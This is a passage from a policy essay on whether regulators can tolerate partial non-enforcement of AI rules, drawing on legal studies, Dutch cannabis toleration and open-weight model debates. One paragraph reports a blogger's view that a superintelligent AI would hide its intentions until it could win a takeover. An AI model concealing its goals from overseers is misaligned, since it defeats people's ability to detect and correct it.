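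Those checks are in some ways more advanced than the ones built into hardware. Of the 20 that *Beyond Training* assesses, 15 rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially. They work when the company running the model cooperates, but none was adequate against a state that ran the model itself. Monitoring individual queries would also intrude on users' privacy far more than counting the operations in a training run.

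## When is it reasonable to leave an AI rule partly unenforced?

An authority can reasonably leave an AI rule partly unenforced when each violation does little harm, someone can undo that harm, and officials could still find the violators if the problem grew. Many minor breaches of AI rules meet these conditions, but the release of a dangerous open-weight model does not. Even when an authority tolerates only minor breaches, companies that obey may lose business to those that don't, and a promise not to enforce the rule may not protect the people who relied on it.

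### Does one bad rule weaken respect for others?

Legal theorists have long assumed that people become more willing to break other laws when they consider one law unjust. Janice Nadler found no experiment that had tested this, so she ran three and reported them in *Flouting the Law* (2005).

In the first, 98 undergraduates read six newspaper stories, three of them about laws. The laws covered the seizure of property linked to crime, income tax on the middle class, and landlords' power to search tenants' homes without a warrant. Nadler randomly assigned each student to versions that made the laws seem either just or unjust. A different experimenter then asked the students, supposedly for a separate study, how likely they were to do eight illegal things, such as speeding, copying software or eating food in a shop without paying.

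Students who had read about unjust laws said they were more likely to break the law than the comparison group did. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations, which means the average student who had read about unjust laws reported a greater willingness to break the law than about 66 percent of the comparison group. Among the individual offenses, only software copying showed a statistically significant difference at the 5 percent level, and tax cheating showed no difference at all. Because there were so few students, the 95 percent confidence interval for the overall effect is wide, from roughly 0.01 to 0.81, so the true effect may be very small.

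The other two experiments used mock trials. Participants learned about David Cash, an 18-year-old who did nothing while his friend murdered a young girl. Some read that Cash went to prison for a year, while others read that he went unpunished. All of them then acted as jurors in the trial of a homeless man who had plainly stolen a shopping trolley and faced life in prison under a "three strikes" law. Jurors who voted not guilty were ignoring the judge's instructions.

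| Share voting not guilty | Cash unpunished | No story about Cash | Cash punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 43% | 40% | 41% |
| Women | 46% | 42% | 32% |
| Men | 38% | 38% | 57% |
| Adults recruited online | 39% | 24% | 16% |

Among the students, the story made no overall difference, because it affected women and men in opposite ways. Nadler had not predicted this and could not fully explain it. Among the 149 adults, those who read that Cash went unpunished were much more likely to ignore the judge than those who read that he went to prison. But neither group differed reliably from the adults who read nothing about him, so the injustice may have made people defiant, or the just outcome may have made them more obedient.

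In the mock trials, the injustice was that somebody escaped punishment. A government that tolerates violations therefore cannot assume that leniency protects respect for the law. People may resent a foolish rule, but they may also resent seeing someone get away with serious harm. (The file-sharing research suggested that harsh enforcement can backfire too.)

Nadler measured intentions and mock verdicts, not actual lawbreaking, and did not test how long the effect lasted. She also could not rule out that the stories simply put people in a bad mood. Most people know little about the law. Nadler cites a survey of four American states in which residents' beliefs about criminal law mostly followed their own moral views, whatever their state's law said. Few people would notice if a regulator ignored late paperwork from AI developers. Public attitudes would be much more likely to change if a famous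 company escaped punishment after a serious accident.

### The cost to companies that comply

Suppose two companies sell similar hiring software, and each earns $500,000 a year before paying for a bias test that the law requires and that costs $100,000. If only one company pays for the test, the other can cut its prices by a total of $100,000 and still earn as much as its competitor. Customers who cannot tell the products apart will buy the cheaper one, so tolerating noncompliance can drive out the companies that comply, which are the ones regulators most want to keep.

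Selective enforcement can also punish openness. In the early 1980s, hundreds of thousands of young American men had not registered for a possible military draft. At first, the government prosecuted only those who had told officials they refused to register or whom others had reported. David Wayte, who had written letters announcing his refusal, argued that the government was punishing him for protesting. The Supreme Court rejected his argument in 1985 because he had not shown that officials chose him because of his views.

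An AI regulator that relies on public documents could unintentionally discourage detailed disclosure. A developer that describes its model's dangerous capabilities in detail gives officials more evidence against it than one that publishes a vague summary. If officials mostly act against developers that disclose more, developers will learn to write vaguer summaries.

### Can companies rely on a promise not to enforce?

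An authority that stops tolerating violations may also want to punish people for the ones it had tolerated. American courts sometimes protect people from punishment if an official wrongly told them their conduct was legal. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned a protest leader's conviction for demonstrating near a courthouse because the police had told the demonstrators they could stand there.

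A promise not to enforce is different, because the official does not claim that the conduct is legal. Zachary Price (2017), in *Reliance on nonenforcement*, asks when the constitutional right to due process should protect people who relied on such a promise. He was responding to federal marijuana and immigration policies that had encouraged many people with little legal knowledge to take large risks based on assurances that did not formally bind the government.

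Price thinks people who relied on a president's promise not to enforce a law should usually have no defence if they are later prosecuted. Congress makes the law, and if such promises barred later prosecutions, a president could in effect suspend any statute. He makes exceptions where prosecution would be especially unfair, or where allowing a defence would have little effect on the division of power between the president and Congress.

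The blog post *When Due Process Reliance Defenses May Bar Enforcement* gives an example of a limited defence. Suppose a marijuana business reports its activities to state regulators while federal policy is to leave such businesses alone. If that policy changes, federal prosecutors should not be able to use those reports, because the government encouraged the owner to make what amounts to a confession. They could still prosecute using evidence they found themselves.

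Mary Fan, in *Legalization Conflicts and Reliance Defenses*, would protect more people. She considers cases where one government legalises something that another still treats as a crime. She argues that if the officials responsible for enforcing the criminal law expressly accept the legalisation, it is reasonable to trust them, and punishing people who did so would be a trap. She acknowledges the objection that this could reward officials for ignoring the law.

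Both arguments would do little to protect an exporter who relied on the Commerce Department's promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The department never told exporters that shipping without the necessary licence was lawful, so Price's general view would leave them exposed. Fan's argument may not cover them either, because no other government had authority to legalise exports from the United States. *Reliance Defenses in the Trump Era and Beyond* warns that people can face this problem whenever a new president reverses the last one's enforcement priorities.

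### Why tolerate violations at all?

Lawmakers often have to write AI rules before they know which uses are dangerous. Suppose a law requires safety documents for every modified model. It would cover both a student who adapts a small model to sort recipes and a criminal who adapts one to write malicious software. Punishing the student would protect nobody, but lawmakers cannot list every dangerous modification in advance, so they may prefer a broad rule that officials enforce only in serious cases.

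Van de Camp (1997), a Dutch member of parliament, argued in *Gedogen in Nederland* that toleration undermines legal certainty and equal treatment, and asked the government to write new laws that would make it unnecessary. This is a good aim when lawmakers understand the conduct and can amend the rule quickly. It is harder to achieve for AI because a model's abilities may change considerably while a bill is before parliament.

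Officials can also learn which violations cause harm by tolerating some of them, if they collect better information than the FAA did on drones. An AI regulator could require companies that benefit from its leniency to report accidents and misuse, but it would first need to settle whether it could use the reports against them.

### Dutch coffee shops and the back door

Selling cannabis is a crime in the Netherlands, but prosecutors take no action against coffee shops that meet published conditions, as the Government of the Netherlands' *Toleration policy regarding soft drugs and coffee shops* explains. The official aim is to keep people who use soft drugs from coming into contact with hard drugs.

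The Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *Sale of cannabis in coffeeshops* lists the conditions under which coffee shops may sell cannabis. A shop may sell each customer up to 5 grams a day and keep up to 500 grams in stock. It may not sell hard drugs, serve alcohol, admit minors, advertise or disturb the neighbourhood. Municipalities decide whether to allow coffee shops at all. Where they do, an owner usually needs an operating permit and a written toleration statement, and the municipality can refuse a permit to someone with criminal connections.

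Owners therefore know how to avoid prosecution, and officials can act against a shop that breaks the conditions without acting against the whole trade. In 2023 and 2024, municipalities recorded 38 violations, mostly by shops with too much stock. They issued some formal warnings and closed some shops temporarily. Parts of the policy are still informal. For example, shops may serve only residents of the Netherlands, but not all municipalities enforce this.

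The policy also has a large gap, because coffee shops may sell cannabis but, outside a current experiment, nobody may grow it for them. A shop that sells 5 grams to each of 300 customers in a day needs 1,500 grams, three times the stock it may hold, and all of it comes from illegal suppliers. The Dutch call this the "back door" problem. Robin Hofmann, a criminologist at Maastricht University, told Courthouse News that the policy had "effectively operated as a subsidy program for organized crime".

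In October 1996 the Dutch justice minister sent parliament a memorandum on the limits of toleration (Ministerie van Justitie, *Gedogen in Nederland*, 1996). The memorandum accepts toleration only in exceptional cases, such as when enforcement would be plainly unfair or would harm the interest the rule protects. Toleration must also be temporary and explicit, follow a careful weighing of interests, and remain subject to oversight. Van Heemst, Korthals and De Graaf (1997), in *Gedogen in Nederland*, called these criteria usable but wanted less toleration, especially where it damaged the government's credibility.

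The coffee shop policy meets the requirement to be explicit much better than the requirement to be temporary, since it dates from the 1970s. It has lasted partly because each alternative has opponents. Closing the shops would send customers to street dealers, while legalising the whole trade would require a political decision that successive governments avoided.

The Netherlands is now testing a legal cannabis supply. Since 7 April 2025, coffee shops in ten municipalities have had to sell cannabis from a group of at most ten licensed growers, while ten other municipalities keep the old policy for comparison. The change also needed some tolerance, and officials did not enforce the ban on illegal hashish in the ten test municipalities until 1 September 2025, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie bij onderzoek ‘Experiment Gesloten Coffeeshopketen’* (2026).

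*Onderzoek Experiment Gesloten Coffeeshopketen* (Mennes, Hoorens and colleagues, 2026) reports the first results. The researchers interviewed 85 people involved in the experiment and surveyed 865 customers and 441 people who lived or worked near the shops. Shops in the test municipalities offered more varied products than before, and the average price of marijuana fell further than in the comparison group. Hashish became more expensive. Visits to the shops, customers' health and how often they used cannabis did not change measurably.

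Some customers still bought from illegal dealers, mainly because the dealers charged less. In the test municipalities, customers also bought more hashish per illegal purchase than before, possibly because the licensed growers had supplied too little at first. These early findings cover only about three months of the experiment, according to the ministry, and municipalities were not assigned at random.

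If a government let companies use an unapproved open-weight model but prosecuted anyone who hosted it, companies that wanted the model would get it from foreign sites or anonymous uploaders, who are less likely to check the files for tampering. Officials who decide to tolerate the use of a model therefore also need to decide where users may get it.

### Four tests

The cases suggest four questions to ask before tolerating a violation. Is the harm of one violation small? Can someone reverse that harm? Will the authority see the violation? Can the authority hold someone responsible?

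| Violation | Small harm? | Reversible? | Visible? | Someone responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small modified model without the required documents | Usually | The missing documents, yes; the release, no | If the maker posts it publicly | Often, unless the maker is anonymous |
| A frontier open-weight release without required tests | Possibly not | No | Yes, but only after publication | Yes, if the developer is within reach |
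| A missing disclosure | Usually | Mostly | Often not | Yes |
| A diverted chip shipment | Depends on its size | Rarely | Often not | The exporter, but seldom the buyer |

The first two questions matter most. If a violation could cause severe harm that nobody can undo, seeing it and knowing who did it will not help the victims. The answers to the other two show whether an authority could start enforcing the rule if its first judgment proved wrong.

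Small modified models are the best candidates for tolerance, because most do nothing that the original could not do, and pursuing every hobbyist would waste an agency's time. But an agency should not be as lenient with someone who modifies a model specifically to help with a serious crime, however small the model is.

A rule on frontier open-weight releases is a poor candidate for partial enforcement, even if most releases turn out to be harmless. If a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion in damage, the expected damage is $50 million. Nobody can retrieve the weights once they are published, so an authority has to act before then. A government that cannot reach the developer has to prepare for the release instead.

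A regulator can usually be more patient about **a missing disclosure**, because the company can still publish the document late and the regulator can set a deadline. But a company that publishes nothing may fall outside the rule, as in New York, so a regulator that tolerates missing disclosures needs the power to ask why they are missing. It should be much less patient if the missing document concerns a model's ability to help make weapons, or if people are losing jobs or loans in the meantime.

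Considering only a single violation can be misleading, as diverted chip shipments show. Eight smuggled chips will not train a frontier model, but 1,000 such shipments might. If officials announced that they would ignore shipments of fewer than ten chips, smugglers could split large orders into small ones, and would. Officials can still investigate the biggest shipments first, but they should not promise to ignore the rest.

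### Waiting for the first foreshock

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander doubts that unrestricted open-weight models can last, because anyone can retrain them to commit crimes. But he argues for waiting until a limited disaster, which he calls the "first foreshock", before trying to ban them.

He thinks the public "hates preparing for impending threats" but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once something has happened, so people who campaign for early restrictions use up a lot of goodwill and will probably lose. He would campaign early only when waiting for a first, smaller incident would be too late.

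He thinks a takeover by a superintelligent AI meets that condition, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. Criminal hacking doesn't meet it, because although hackers might do billions of dollars of damage, he expects the government to act long before the internet collapses. He also sees some benefit in waiting, since open weights let people own an AI system without needing a company's permission, and defenders might protect themselves better than he expects.

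Biological attacks are the difficult case. Alexander points out that most past attackers have been incompetent, and that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of non-state attacks is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective, so an early attack might kill two people instead of one, and the government would respond before anyone could kill thousands.

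He identifies the strongest objection himself. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between those two points. A simple model shows how much this matters. If attempts occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, and the interval lasts *T* years, the chance of no warning is:

*P*(no attempt) = *e*^(−λ*T*)

| AI-assisted attempts per year | Interval of 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
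|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 2 | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| 6 | 5% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, which would move the world down the table. Even if attacks don't become more frequent, he expects hacking to alarm the public first. Both replies are plausible, but the first depends on attackers trying before they can do much harm. Those attempts would also serve as a warning only if investigators discovered that the attackers had used AI.

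The government needs time to respond, too. With two attempts a year and an interval of one year, the chance of no warning is 14 percent. If a ban takes six months to pass, only an attempt in the first six months comes early enough, and the chance of no useful warning rises to 37 percent. A ban would also leave existing models in circulation, so it would help only if developers had not yet released the more dangerous ones, and foreign developers might still release them afterwards.

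Alexander's prediction has already had a modest test. A DeepSeek model was reportedly used in the attack on South Korean financial institutions, but by early December 2026 the United States had not imposed a general ban in response. This does not refute him, because the victims were in another country and the attack was far from catastrophic. But it suggests that the first foreshock may have to be close to home, or quite large, before American politicians act.

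His argument is much stronger for hacking than for biology. Hackers attack constantly, so society is likely to get many warnings, and companies can repair software and recover some of their losses. A biological attack could spread before anyone understood the warning. A government could reasonably delay a general ban while still requiring developers to test their most capable models for dangerous biological abilities before release.

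### Alternatives to a rule that nobody enforces

Governments often have better choices than enacting a broad rule and then ignoring most violations.

| Tool | What it needs to work | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Decline to enact the rule | Other laws that cover serious harm | Small modified models |
| Bind only large developers | A measure of size that tracks danger | Frontier models |
| Require notice instead of permission | Staff who read the notices and have time to act | Disclosures and planned releases |
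| Publish a non-enforcement policy with an end date | A deadline that companies believe | Late disclosures |
| Concentrate on named targets | Good information about the worst violators | Chip diversion |
| Use liability | A defendant whom victims can identify and who can pay | Harm caused by established companies |
| Invest in resilience | Money and clear responsibility before the harm occurs | Models that no government can recall |

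Declining to enact a rule avoids turning harmless people into lawbreakers, and hacking and fraud remain crimes whether or not the offender uses AI. But a legislature that does nothing may be unprepared when a new danger appears. Lawmakers who want to wait, as Alexander suggests, could draft the restriction now and agree on what evidence would lead them to pass it.

Rules that cover only large developers exempt hobbyists, so officials don't have to ignore violations by them. In guidelines from 2025, the European Commission generally treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For the earlier example of a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 4 × 10²⁴. Training its 100 billion parameters on another billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly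 1/6,700 of the threshold. Most hobbyists will never come close. The weakness of this approach is that a modification that takes little computation can sometimes remove a model's safeguards.

Notice worked for public encryption code because the government had already decided to let people publish it. An AI regulator that might want to stop a release needs notice early enough to examine the model beforehand. It also needs legal power to intervene, or the developer can publish on schedule regardless of what the regulator finds.

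A non-enforcement policy should state which violations it covers, who qualifies, when it ends and whether officials may later punish violations committed while it was in effect. If companies have to report problems in return for leniency, the agency should also promise not to use those reports against them. The end date works only if the agency has a record of keeping its deadlines.

An agency can concentrate its enforcement on a few companies if it knows which ones matter most. For chip exports, it might focus on the largest buyers in countries where chips have gone missing. Choosing companies by the number of chips involved would also make it harder to accuse the agency of punishing political opponents.

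Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes instead of requiring it to follow a detailed rule. This gives the company too little incentive to prevent harm that could exceed its assets. Suppose a release has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage, so the expected damage is $10 million. A developer with $100 million in assets can lose only that amount, so its own expected loss is $1 million. It has no financial reason to spend $5 million to eliminate the risk, although society would gain if it did. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could estimate the risk. Victims must also prove which model caused the harm and who is to blame, which is difficult after several people have modified the weights.

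Resilience means making society better able to withstand harmful uses of AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides this into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. For example, governments could help hospitals defend against hackers by repairing software faster, and reopen after an attack by keeping backups. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that some developers release models with no safeguards, so society cannot rely on safeguards alone. Resilience also protects people from models whose developers a government cannot reach.

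In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* supports part of this with evidence from medicine and other high-stakes fields, where organisations are often decades behind the latest methods because they have to show that a system is safe. Criminals don't have to show that their tools are safe, so they may adopt AI faster than hospitals do.

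Governments have also been reluctant to pay for resilience. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* acknowledges this, even though it prefers resilience to restricting what companies may release. If Alexander is right that the public dislikes preparing for disasters, a government that waits for a foreshock before restricting AI may also delay funding the defences that would make waiting safer.
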